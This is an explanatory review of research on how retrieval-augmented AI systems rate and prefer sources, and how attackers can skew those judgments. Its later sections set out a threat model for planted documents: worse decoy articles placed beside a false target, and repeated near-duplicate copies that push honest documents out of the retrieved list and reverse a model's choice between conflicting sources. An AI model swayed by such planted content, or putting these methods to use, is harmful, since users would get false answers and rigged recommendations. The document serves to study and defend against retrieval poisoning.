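# How decoy and planted documents change the way retrieval-augmented AI systems rate sources

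## How retrieval-augmented systems judge sources

A retrieval-augmented system is a language model that answers a query using documents retrieved from a fixed collection or the open web. Examples include chat assistants with web search and help desks that answer from a company's own files. Retrieval supplies facts that were missing from the model's training or have changed since. But documents contradict one another and some are wrong, so the system, like a librarian or journalist, has to decide which ones to trust.

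A document's source is the person, outlet, institution or site whose name it carries, and a source's standing is how much the system trusts it. Anyone who can publish a page can add to what the system fetches and try to raise or lower a source's standing. How well this works depends on the stage at which the system judges a source and what it normally bases that judgment on.

### From query to answer

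In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) imitated the steps of a typical system. They started with a contested question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. Software rewrote the question as search queries, and Google's search service returned the top 20 pages for each. A script reduced every page to plain text, without its web address, and cut the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small model scored each window by how closely it matched the question, and they kept only the best window from each page. They then placed two of these passages, one supporting yes and one supporting no, in a large language model's context (the text it reads before it writes), and the model answered yes or no.

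A search agent runs this loop several times. It reasons about what it has found, issues a new query, reads the results, and stops when it has enough for an answer or reaches its search limit.

A retrieval-augmented system can judge sources at several points. The search engine may favour well-known sites when it ranks pages, before the language model receives any text. An operator may add a filter that scores each fetched document and discards or labels the weak ones. Some filters base that score on how much the documents agree with one another. The language model also weighs the passages as it writes, with no separate step that anyone could inspect. When the system chooses something for the user, such as a hotel or a research paper, its choice also determines whose offer the user sees.

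How a model can judge a source depends on what information it receives. Wan and colleagues gave models only the text of each passage and found that the features people use to judge credibility had little effect. Scientific references or a neutral tone left a passage as persuasive as before or made it slightly less so, while a closer match to the question made it substantially more persuasive. The experiments used models from 2023, including LLaMA-2 and GPT-4.

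In a more recent test, *DeepStress*, Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) replaced the search tool of twelve systems with a generator of artificial documents. Some of these documents had the address of a known fake-news site and a matching style, although their facts were correct. Search-R1, a small open search agent, answered correctly in 78% to 80% of runs whether all, half or none of its documents looked respectable. GPT-5-mini at low reasoning effort declined to answer more often when documents looked less respectable, in 22.5% of runs instead of 14%. Every system still answered in many runs where all the documents looked disreputable. Answering was not in itself a mistake, since the facts were correct, but the documents' appearance made hardly any difference to how several of the open agents responded.

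### Three forms of standing

Experiments observe standing as a score, as a preference or as a recommendation, and a result in one form need not hold in another.

A score is an explicit rating, such as the 1.0 GPT-4o gave reuters.com when asked to rate websites between 0 and 1. It added that Reuters was known for accurate reporting. Other researchers use scales of 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, or labels such as "low" and "high". Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed 175 papers in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* and found no standard scale, so a one-point drop in one experiment is hard to compare with a one-point drop in another.

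A model's preference between sources shows only when they conflict. Suppose it retrieves two tables that give different nationalities for a person named Sarah Kim, one attributed to a civil registry and the other to a social media user. If someone asks the model for Kim's nationality without mentioning trust, the answer shows which source the model gave more weight. Wan and colleagues measure this preference as a win rate, the share of pairings in which the model's answer agrees with a given passage.

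When an agent recommends something, it chooses for the user, who may never see the alternatives. If someone asks for a hotel with a pool near the station and the agent returns a Booking.com listing, both the source's reputation and the hotel's quality may have influenced the choice, and separating their effects takes some care. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve agent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and papers. A judge that could not see the source checked which of the user's requirements each item met. The study compared items that met the same requirements and rotated every result list so that each item appeared once in each position.

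All twelve models favoured some sites and avoided others. Ten preferred Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia. To test whether these preferences led to worse choices, Song and colleagues also paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, agents that selected exactly one of the two took the worse item in 68% of cases (the median across models and domains). When the sites were swapped, the figure was 2%. Other differences between the listings could explain part of this gap, so the researchers hid the site names and addresses, and the preference weakened. The name alone also had an effect, since agents selected the same item more often under a preferred site's name than under an avoided site's name.

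### How well models rate outlets

Without web access, a model can rate an outlet only from what it learned in training. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings by Large Language Models*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from their domain names alone. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean an identical order). Their correlation with human experts was 0.50. Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more errors. Five of the nine mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right, because they probably learned from much the same material and can share a mistake.

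In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 outlets and compared their ratings with those of the company NewsGuard. NewsGuard's journalists score sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as correcting errors and disclosing ownership. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* gives 60 as the company's threshold for a reliable site. The models correctly identified 85% to 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on reliable outlets, and the errors affected right-leaning outlets more. GPT-4o mini rated 32% of the reliable outlets unreliable, and Llama 4 Maverick 35%.

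The models could judge an outlet largely from its name. When the researchers removed the homepage and left only the web address, Gemini 1.5 Flash's F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The F1 score balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Loru and colleagues also built an agent on Gemini 2.0 Flash that fetched an outlet's homepage and up to two news articles linked from it, scored the outlet from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and gave a final verdict. On 27 Italian outlets, it identified all the unreliable ones but again struggled with the reliable ones, with lower accuracy than in the main experiment. The language, model and procedure also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of web access. The agent did not search for what others had written about the outlet.

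A language model cannot judge a new site by its name. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, therefore withheld the names of 300 sites and judged them by 25,141 of their articles. A language model checked each article against evidence from a Google search and looked for propaganda, bias and misleading headlines. Articles from the latest year had full weight, those from the year before had half, and those from two years before had a third. A small decision tree turned the factuality results into a grade for each site, which matched the expert grade in 95% of cases, compared with 90% without the weighting by date. An earlier method that relied on the model's prior knowledge reached about 85%, and most of its errors were on the 30 newest sites. However, someone who publishes a page today can affect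 a rating based on search results if the search returns that page, but cannot affect a rating based on what the model already knows.

The expert grades in that study came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a disputed rating website that many of these experiments use as their standard. *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research* (2026) shows that its credibility grade combines factual reporting with political bias, the rated site's traffic and a freedom score for the site's home country. Twelve of thirteen countries with strained relations to the United States carry the label "total oppression". A model that reproduces the grade may therefore be partly reproducing popularity and nationality. It may also have memorized the grade. In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) found that three open-weight models matched expert ratings of 47 American and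 German outlets well, and public opinion less well. But in 1.8% of its explanations, one of the models, GPT-oss-120b, named a rating dataset that the researchers were using for comparison.

Studies of assistants with live web search mostly grade the pages the assistants cite rather than asking the assistants to rate them. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2026) tested four assistants on 100 claims about topics prone to misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, and GPT-4o cited non-credible sources more often on sensitive topics. *SourceBench* (2026) used a language model fine-tuned on human grades to score 3,996 web sources from twelve search systems.

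### Which source wins a conflict

When a study uses real outlets, it is hard to separate the effect of the type of source from the effect of what a model has read about that outlet. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) therefore invented both the facts and the sources. They built 7,440 pairs of descriptions of fictional entities such as people, buildings and products. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth or a headquarters, and both versions were plausible. The sources were newspapers and government agencies of fictional places, private persons with common American names, and social media handles. Thirteen open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families had to choose between the two versions, labelled A and B.

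The researchers first measured how probable answer A was when neither description named a source. Call this prompt C. They then added a source to each description, which gives prompt C′, and measured again. The source preference score is the difference:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

The probabilities of A and B add up to one in both terms. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 at first, and 0.65 once A is attributed to a newspaper and B to a private person. The score is 0.15 in favour of the newspaper. The subtraction removes any preference for A unrelated to the sources. Averaging the scores over all pairs, each shown in both orders, gives the model's preference between two types of source.

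Every model favoured information with a named source over information marked as having none. The combined ranking put government first, then newspapers, with private persons and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the thirteen models ranked both government and newspapers above both kinds of individual. All models also tended to favour newspapers with larger stated circulations and accounts with more stated followers. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects. The order changed little when the models could also reply that the question had no answer, which most seldom did. But simply repeating the lower-ranked source's information can reverse the order.

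These were small and mid-sized models, and they picked a letter without reasoning first. Newer systems still respond to stated reliability, however. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, took exam questions that GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models answered correctly and added a wrong answer from another source. The prompt stated how accurate that source had been in the past but gave no evidence for it. The higher the stated accuracy, the more often the models switched to the wrong answer.

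### Asking a model and watching it

Schuster and colleagues also showed each model two sources, with no conflicting facts, and asked which was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons (15 contrasts across 13 models), the stated preference ran in the same direction as the model's behaviour when facts conflicted, and was significantly stronger. In 38, it ran in the opposite direction. For example, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people when facts conflicted but rated older people as more credible when asked. The models' stated preferences were also more alike than their behaviour.

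The same gap appears with real brands. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to rank outlets, journals and shops, and separately to choose between items with the same meaning attributed to different sources. How well the models' rankings matched their choices varied widely by model and type of source. GPT-4.1-Mini appeared to favour accounts with fewer followers when asked, but accounts with more followers when choosing. Some other models were also inconsistent about follower counts, which fits poorly with the uniform result of Schuster and colleagues. But the tasks differed, since Khan and colleagues asked for the better journalism and showed credentials in place of the sources' names, while Schuster and colleagues asked for a fact.

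Context also affects which source a model chooses. The models in that study chose a paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the topic was health and 19% of the time when it was computer vision, so a single trust score per source cannot describe how they choose.

Older models showed an even wider gap between how they rated sources and how they used them in answers. Wan and colleagues had them rate single passages for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, and the ratings barely predicted which passage's answer the models gave when passages conflicted. Having a model score sources before it answers may therefore be a poor guide to how it will use them. A manipulation could leave a source's score unchanged and still make the model answer from a conflicting source, or it could lower the score without affecting the answer.

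### What the attacker can do

The threat model, the set of powers the attacker is assumed to have, is modest. The attacker can publish documents by setting up a website, posting on a forum or contributing to a collection that accepts outside documents, and can choose their wording, their number and the name on each. The attacker cannot change honest documents, the search engine's code, the system's instructions or the model itself. A planted document is one that the attacker publishes so that the system will fetch it and judge differently. The target is the document, source or claim whose standing the attacker wants to change.

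Pages with many authors are a borderline case under this definition. Rousseau and colleagues mention an attack that poisons existing user-generated pages because research agents fetch them repeatedly. An attacker who adds a comment changes the page the system reads without altering what other people wrote. The attacker can also use a false name, because a name on a page doesn't prove who wrote it. Khan and colleagues found that models treat a brand and its web addresses alike if they look similar, and warn that impersonators could exploit this.

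An attacker may want the system to rate a planted document more highly, favor it over conflicting sources, or endorse its content. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) examines endorsement, using manipulated web content. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the system gives the answer or recommendation the attacker wanted. That rate needs to be compared with a baseline from the same system without planted documents. With no attacker involved, the agents in Song and colleagues' study chose the worse item in a median 19% of the comparisons where they selected only one, even between sites they neither clearly preferred nor avoided.

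## A worse document placed beside the target

An attacker who wants a system to trust a weak document can leave it unchanged and publish a second one that is similar but plainly worse, so that the first looks better by comparison. Marketing researchers reported this effect in shoppers in 1982, and it is called the decoy effect, the attraction effect or asymmetric dominance. Language models sometimes show it too, but the evidence that it raises the credibility ratings they give comes almost entirely from one preprint with serious flaws.

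### How a decoy works

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, use the example of three applicants for a nursing job that requires two equally important skills:

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 years | 6 years |
| B (competitor) | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

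C has less experience than A in both clinical decisions and patient care. C has less experience than B in clinical decisions but more in patient care. This is called "asymmetric dominance" because A is better than C in both skills, while B is better than C in only one. A recruiter has no reason to hire C while A is available, so C's application should not affect the choice between A and B. The decoy effect occurs when adding C makes the recruiter more likely to choose A.

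This breaks two rules of choice theory. Regularity is the rule that adding an option never raises the probability of choosing one that was already there. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is stricter: the ratio between the probabilities of A and B stays the same whatever else is on offer. It follows from Luce's choice axiom, which Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, write as

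P(i | S) = v_i / Σ v_j, summed over every option j in S

where S is the set of options and v_i is the strength of option i. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 1, so that the recruiter picks each half the time. Adding C with a strength of 0.25 gives 44% for A, 44% for B and 11% for C. Both original candidates lose a little, and the ratio between them stays at one to one. If the recruiter instead starts choosing A 60% of the time, both rules fail.

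A credibility score is not a share of a total, so the corresponding assumption is simpler. A document's score should depend only on the query and the document, not on what else the system retrieved. A system that scores each document in a separate call meets this condition automatically. *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) contrasts labels made this way with those of human judges, who may consider a document very relevant until they see a better one and then shift their threshold. When a system puts several documents into one context, their scores may depend on one another.

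A model's rating of one document can reasonably depend on the documents beside it. If one article reports that a journal retracted the trial behind another, a careful reader will trust the second article less. But a crude version of a false claim is no evidence for a more polished version, so a model that rates the polished one higher because the crude one is beside it has made a mistake.

Researchers haven't settled why the effect occurs, even in people. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, explain it with a shopper who can't decide between a half-litre bottle of water at $1.19 and a more expensive cola. Adding a quarter-litre bottle of water at $1.09 makes the larger bottle an obvious bargain, since it holds twice as much for ten cents more. The smaller bottle is the decoy, and it gives the shopper an easy comparison that favours the larger one, the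 target.

Economists have also proposed explanations based on the range of values among the options. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) contrasts two of these explanations. They predict opposite results for the nurses. Adding C widens the range of clinical experience from three years to four but leaves the range of patient-care experience unchanged. Under "relative thinking", a given difference counts for less when the range is wider, so A's three-year deficit in clinical experience seems smaller and A becomes more attractive. Under "focusing", the wider range draws attention to clinical experience, where B is ahead, so A becomes less attractive.

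The effect in humans also has limits. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) describes it as robust when people choose by value but inconsistent when they judge what they see, with some experiments finding a reversal. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) says the effect once seemed large and easy to replicate, but that recent research has raised doubts about its scope. Valkanova and Yordanov acknowledge failed replications, but say the effect reappears reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Fetched documents seldom have those features, because they aren't described by two clear numbers.

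### Earlier studies of search, products and hiring

In search, the first evidence came from people paid to judge document relevance. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Eickhoff in which crowd workers saw one relevant document and two irrelevant ones. When one of the irrelevant documents was distinctly worse than the other, the workers tended to rate the better of those two as more relevant.

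Chen and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the logs of three user studies, covering 841 search sessions and 2,685 queries. They counted a result as having a decoy if a similar but much less relevant document appeared on the same page, and found 792 such results. They compared these with similar results that had no decoy. In a regression that held other conditions constant, people were more likely to click on a result with a decoy and rated it more useful. People who knew less about the topic gave these results higher usefulness ratings, and people were less likely to click on them when the task was harder. However, the decoys were not assigned at random, so pages with decoys may have differed from other pages in ways the regression did not control for.

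The same study compared retrieval models by how often they returned a document together with its decoy, accounting for how well they retrieved relevant material. Two neural models, TCT-ColBERT and SPLADE++, retrieved well and were less vulnerable. An attacker's decoy has no effect unless the system retrieves it along with the target. Because the two documents are similar, a query that matches one will often match the other, but a filter that removes weak documents may discard the decoy before the model reads it.

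Early tests on language models gave mixed results. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose one of several frying pans, phones, cars or properties. In one example, the options are a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40, a $350 phone rated 60 (the target), and a decoy that is worse than the $350 phone but not worse than the $130 one. Their bias score is the share of cases in which the model picks the target with the decoy present, minus the share without it. A score of 0 means the decoy had no effect, and a negative score means the model picked the target less often when the decoy was present.

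Flan-T5, a model trained to follow instructions, scored +0.20 when the target was the cheaper product and −0.18 when it was the more expensive one. Mistral-Instruct showed the opposite pattern, scoring −0.03 and +0.24. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that instruction training introduces or strengthens human-like biases. Their decoy results support this only in part. For example, when the target was the more expensive product, the original GPT-3 scored −0.15 and its most heavily tuned successor in the test scored −0.02, so the decoy affected the tuned model's choices less.

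The effect was more consistent in the hiring study. Valkanova and Yordanov asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six occupations, using two qualifications per job, as in the nursing example. Both models strongly favoured certain positions or letters in the list, so the researchers presented the candidates in every possible order and averaged the results. Adding the decoy raised the target's chances in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, and the average rise was larger with GPT-4. The exception was mechanical engineers, but the target gained significantly there too when the researchers gave the decoy the same degree as the target.

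They also tried decoys with every other combination of qualifications. A decoy worse only than the competitor helped the competitor, and one worse than both had little influence. A warning in the prompt about the decoy effect did not remove it.

Valkanova and Yordanov note that a candidate could exploit this by sending a second, fake CV that is slightly worse than the real one. A decoy can also appear by accident, such as when a database still holds a candidate's old CV or when the retrieval step fetches too broadly. But their models chose between people described by two qualifications, given as years of experience or educational degrees. Judging an article's credibility is a different task, and a decoy may change which option a model chooses without changing the scores it would give.

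### A false article beside a worse one

Liu and He (2024) tested credibility ratings directly in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*. For each of three questions about COVID-19 treatments, they built a search session of four queries. The articles to rate included a correct one, a false one (the target), and either a decoy that was more obviously false than the target or a random article. The decoy's effect is the difference between the target's average rating when shown with the decoy and its average rating when shown with the random article.

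They analysed ratings from 540 people and ran the same task on nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several versions of Llama 3, with 45 runs per prompt. In the main experiment the models had session memory, meaning that earlier queries, documents and ratings stayed in the context while they rated new ones. The effect mostly disappeared without it. GPT-4o's rating of the false target rose on all three topics, but some other ratings fell by just as much:

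| Model | Topic | Target beside a random article | Target beside the decoy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 3.02 | 3.51 | +0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 2.88 | 3.27 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 3.29 | 3.62 | +0.33 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 4.04 | 3.53 | −0.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 2.75 | 2.28 | −0.47 |

Llama-3-8B rated the target higher beside the decoy on two topics. The two Llama models with 70 billion parameters each did so on one.

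Changes of this size could affect which documents a system keeps. Suppose an operator's filter keeps every document with a score of at least 3. Going by GPT-4o's average scores for topic 2, the filter would have rejected the false article when it was placed beside the random one and kept it when it was placed beside the decoy.

People showed no overall effect. Liu and He did find effects in some subgroups, but these are weak evidence because examining enough subgroups will turn up a few differences by chance. At the usual 5% threshold, twenty comparisons with no real effect produce one statistically significant result on average.

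### Why the result is hard to interpret

When the decoy replaces the random article, the model gains a bad document that resembles the target and also loses an unrelated one. The decoy might have raised GPT-4o's rating, or something in the random article might have lowered it in the other condition. A third condition, with only the correct article and the target, would help separate these explanations. So would a condition with an equally bad article that did not resemble the target, since a decoy differs from other bad documents by resembling the target.

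A more general contrast could also produce the result. *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) deals with a bias in which the surrounding context shifts the scores that models give for relevance. If a terrible article makes a model more lenient towards everything around it, the correct article's rating should rise along with the target's. The way to check is to subtract one change from the other:

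D = (T_decoy − T_random) − (C_decoy − C_random)

Here T is the average rating of the target, a false article, and C is the average rating of the correct article. If both rise by 0.4, D is zero and the decoy has given the target no advantage over the correct article. The higher rating might still get the target past a filter with a fixed threshold, but the model would have no new reason to prefer it when the two articles conflict. Liu and He's tables leave out the correct article's ratings, so readers can't calculate D.

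The set-up also differs from classic asymmetric dominance, where each of the two main options is better at something, as A and B are in the nursing example. Here, the correct article about a treatment is more credible than both the false target and the decoy. If only credibility counts, the decoy is worse than both of the other articles, and decoys of that kind had little influence in the hiring study. The false target may have been better than the correct article in some other way, such as fluency or how closely it matched the query. Without evidence of such a trade-off, it is safer to describe the result as a change in ratings when a worse document is present than as the decoy effect seen in shoppers.

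The statistics make the result look more certain than it is. Running one prompt 45 times shows how much a model's rating varies from run to run, but not whether the result would hold for other articles. The reported t-values, which compare the difference between two averages with the random variation in the ratings, fit a sample of 180 ratings per condition, or 45 runs of four queries. Yet each topic had at most four different target articles. A standard correction for repeated measurements divides the number of ratings by

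1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same prompt. With 45 runs and a correlation of 0.5, chosen here only as an illustration, the divisor is 23. The 180 ratings would then carry about as much information as eight independent ones.

This also undermines the comparison behind Liu and He's conclusion that the decoy effect is more widespread in models than in humans. The 540 people differ in their habits and knowledge, whereas 45 runs of one model differ only in the randomness of its output. Small differences are easier to detect when ratings vary less, so some of the apparent gap between models and people may come from how the researchers counted observations.

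The published figures also contain errors. The target averages for Claude 3 Haiku are identical to those for Llama-3-70B, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The averages for Claude 3 Sonnet are the same as Llama-3-70B's in the test without session memory, and they are inconsistent with the t-values printed beside them. At least two of the nine models therefore have no usable averages in the main results. Liu and He posted the preprint on 23 November 2024, and its record shows no revision. Liu's curriculum vitae, whose latest entries date from around the start of 2025, lists it as under review, and the computer-science bibliography dblp has only the preprint. Liu and He also presented a paper on a similar subject at a conference in March 2025, listed by Webis, but it is a separate study of human searchers.

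Liu and He also claim that larger and more recent models are better at telling correct articles from false ones but more likely to overrate a false article beside a decoy. GPT-4o's results fit this claim, as does the fall in GPT-4o-mini's rating on topic 3, but the other usable results don't. Llama-3-8B's rating rose on more topics than either larger Llama model's did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among the strongest models in the test, rated the target lower on topic 1. A rise in one strong model's ratings, on three topics and a handful of articles, is too little to establish a trend across models.

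### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the credibility experiment on models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest later studies test choices between products, people or labels, and their results conflict on whether the effect occurs.

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for the attraction effect and three other ways an added option can change a choice. The models showed all four, although the pattern differed somewhat from the human one. Because users more often want advice than a decision, the researchers also asked for suggestions and lists of pros and cons, and these changed with the options too. Such responses are closer to a search agent's recommendations, though the GPT models were not searching.

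*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found the opposite. The researchers wrote new product choices that the models could not have seen in training, and gave them to people and to their "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person's answers. The people showed the attraction effect, but their twins did not. Using new choices reduces the risk that a model trained on many textbook examples of decoys will recognise one and reproduce the expected answer. But a model imitating a person may behave differently from one choosing for itself.

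Newer models still respond to the context in which they make a choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between products after a cue that stressed either pleasure or usefulness. As with people, the cue affected how often the models chose the premium product. The cue was not a decoy, so the result does not show whether the same models would favour a product because of a worse one beside it.

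Language models that grade answers also seem to change their standards depending on which answers they are comparing. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that even leading models had unstable preferences across different pairs of answers to the same question. They became more consistent when they first wrote down their criteria and used them for every pair. Such a shift in criteria could explain why a document's rating changes with its neighbours, but it would not always favour the document an attacker wants to promote.

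Rajput and colleagues ran the most careful recent test, using jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. The model assigned texts to categories, such as the type of request a bank customer was making. For each text, the researchers measured the odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third label and measured again. They registered their hypotheses and froze the test items before collecting the data, and they made almost 300,000 calls to the model.

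Every type of added label changed the odds by more than the model's normal variation between calls, so the independence assumption failed. Even an unrelated news topic, which received at most 0.1% of the probability, typically changed the odds by a factor of about 1.2 in either direction. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability away from it and moved the odds about 10% towards the correct label, whereas the attraction effect expected from a decoy would have moved them towards the wrong one. Psychologists call this the similarity effect, in which a new option competes mainly with the options it resembles.

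A label similar to the correct answer had no detectable effect when it came last in the list, the position the researchers had chosen in advance for their main test. When it came first, the odds moved about 10% towards the correct answer, as an attraction effect would predict. But a label similar to the wrong answer moved the odds towards the correct answer even more when it came first, so a general attraction effect can't explain both results.

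For comparison, the researchers ran Kev-4B, a model that scores each option separately before turning the scores into probabilities. Its odds between the two original labels hardly changed. The odds shifted more in a Qwen model that read the whole list in its prompt than they did in jev. This fits the idea that an added option works through the shared context, but the options were short category names with one correct answer, and none had a source that could gain or lose trust. On this evidence, an attacker who plants a worse document beside a false article might reduce trust in the article instead of increasing it.

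## Repeated copies of the same content

An attacker can publish the target document again instead of placing a worse document beside it. A document that is identical or almost identical to another in the fetched set is a near-duplicate. Near-duplicates can take up places in the short list of documents that the model reads and repeat the same words in its context. They add no new evidence, but when sources conflict, the repetition alone can reverse the model's choice.

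### Places in the fetched list

Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) explain in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* that a retriever usually scores each document separately for relevance to the query. Two copies of a page therefore score the same, and if one is retrieved, the other probably will be too. Suppose a system keeps five documents, four honest ones and a planted one ranked second. If the attacker publishes two more copies of the planted document, they take third and fourth place and push out two honest documents, so the model reads three planted documents and two honest ones.

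A run of copies is weak evidence of an attack, because copies also fill these lists when there is no attacker. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured roughly threefold redundancy in lists of 15 passages, or about five different passages per list. Some collections hold the same passage in several documents, some indexes store one passage under several identifiers, and systems that combine two search methods can fetch the same passage twice. Cho and Lee (2026) also report in *RARE* that financial reports, legal codes and patents are full of near-identical text.

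How much harm a copy does depends on which document it displaces. Ross and colleagues asked four small models about fictional events and gave them up to five documents, all supporting the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B answered 73% of questions correctly with one document and 72% with five copies of it, but 88% with five documents from different genres, such as news and blogs. The copies themselves did no harm, but they took places that other documents could have filled. When sources disagree, the displaced document may be the only one that contradicts the planted claim.

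### Separating copies from sources

To see whether copies also affect the choice between conflicting sources, Schuster and colleagues tried to reverse their models' usual preference for government agencies over social media users. In one example, a civil registry gives Sarah Kim's date of birth as 14 August 1987, and a social media user gives 15 October 1986. The researchers kept a single government table and added support for the other version in three ways:

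| Condition | Copies of the social media table | Accounts named | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-table majority | 2 | 2 | 33.90 |
| One-table majority | 1 | 2 | 6.17 |
| Repetition | 2 | 1 | 30.04 |

The last column gives the absolute change in each condition's source preference (SP) score, in percentage points, relative to the same conflict when one account has one table. A value of 33.90 is a change of 0.339 in the SP formula.

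In the two-table majority condition, two social media accounts each supplied a copy of the same table, and all thirteen models came to favour the social media version. Either the second account or the second copy could have caused this change, and two other conditions separate them. The one-table majority names both users in the header of a single table, and the models still favoured the government version. The repetition condition shows the same table twice under one username, and every model again favoured the social media version, even though there was no second source.

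A second account adds only about 4 points when the table already appears twice (33.90 − 30.04), while a second copy adds about 28 points when there are already two accounts (33.90 − 6.17). These differences are approximate because the averages leave out the direction in which each model moved.

The models responded more to the copy than to the extra source, whereas a careful reader would do the reverse. Under Bayes' rule, a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by

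P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

If a user would post the same table twice whether or not it was correct, this ratio is 1 and the second post adds no evidence that the table is correct. If a second user had checked the date independently before posting the table, the ratio would be above 1. But the models may have given little weight to a second username in a table header because it was only a few characters long.

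Position may explain part of the shift. The researchers averaged over every order of the tables, but when two of the three tables are copies of the social media version, that version comes first in two thirds of the orders. A model that always chose the first table would pick that version 50% of the time without the extra copy and 67% with it. This 17-point rise is well short of the 30-point shift, so position alone is unlikely to explain the result. An attacker would still benefit from position, since more copies mean more chances of landing in a favoured place.

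Repetition can reverse a model's preference even when the repeated table has no named source. Gemma-3-4B preferred a government table to one marked as having no source by 29.6 points. Showing the unattributed table twice moved that preference by 45.9 points, which reversed it, and the preference also reversed in most of the other models. Repetition had a stronger effect when neither table had a source, so a named source offers some resistance. The amount of resistance depends on the original preference. Gemma-3-4B favoured government over social media by only 3.4 points, and repetition moved that preference by 33.2 points.

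### The illusory truth effect

Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge a statement truer when they have encountered it before. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, trace the effect to a 1977 experiment in which students rated 60 statements in each of three sessions, two weeks apart. The students rated repeated statements as truer, whether they were true or false. *CogBias* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that put the average effect at half a standard deviation. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. The effect can occur even when people know a statement is false, and it can outweigh the credibility of the source.

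The comparison with models is loose. People in these experiments see a statement and judge it later, whereas a model has every copy in its context when it answers. *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a longer interval weakens the effect. People also usually rate one statement at a time, while Schuster and colleagues' models chose between two that could not both be true.

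Bouleimen and colleagues ran a closer equivalent of the human experiment. They told four models to act as social media users and showed them five feeds of four posts each, with one post appearing in every feed. The models then rated that post's claim and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers collected ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment in separate runs, because a rise in all four would suggest that repetition makes a claim more familiar in general, not specifically more believable.

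Repetition raised Gemma-3-4B's truth ratings by 0.98 points, more than its ratings on any other measure. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's truth ratings by 1.01 but its importance ratings by 1.18, which fits general familiarity better than an effect specific to truth. Llama-3.1-8B's truth ratings rose by only 0.10, and GPT-5-nano's did not change significantly. The first three models were also tested in Schuster and colleagues' study, where all of them favored the repeated table. Llama-3.1-8B can therefore choose a repeated claim over a conflicting one while rating repeated claims barely any truer, so here too a model's ratings are a poor guide to its choices.

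Repetition also helped doubtful claims most. The researchers fitted the line

r′ = r + offset + (r − 4) × tilt

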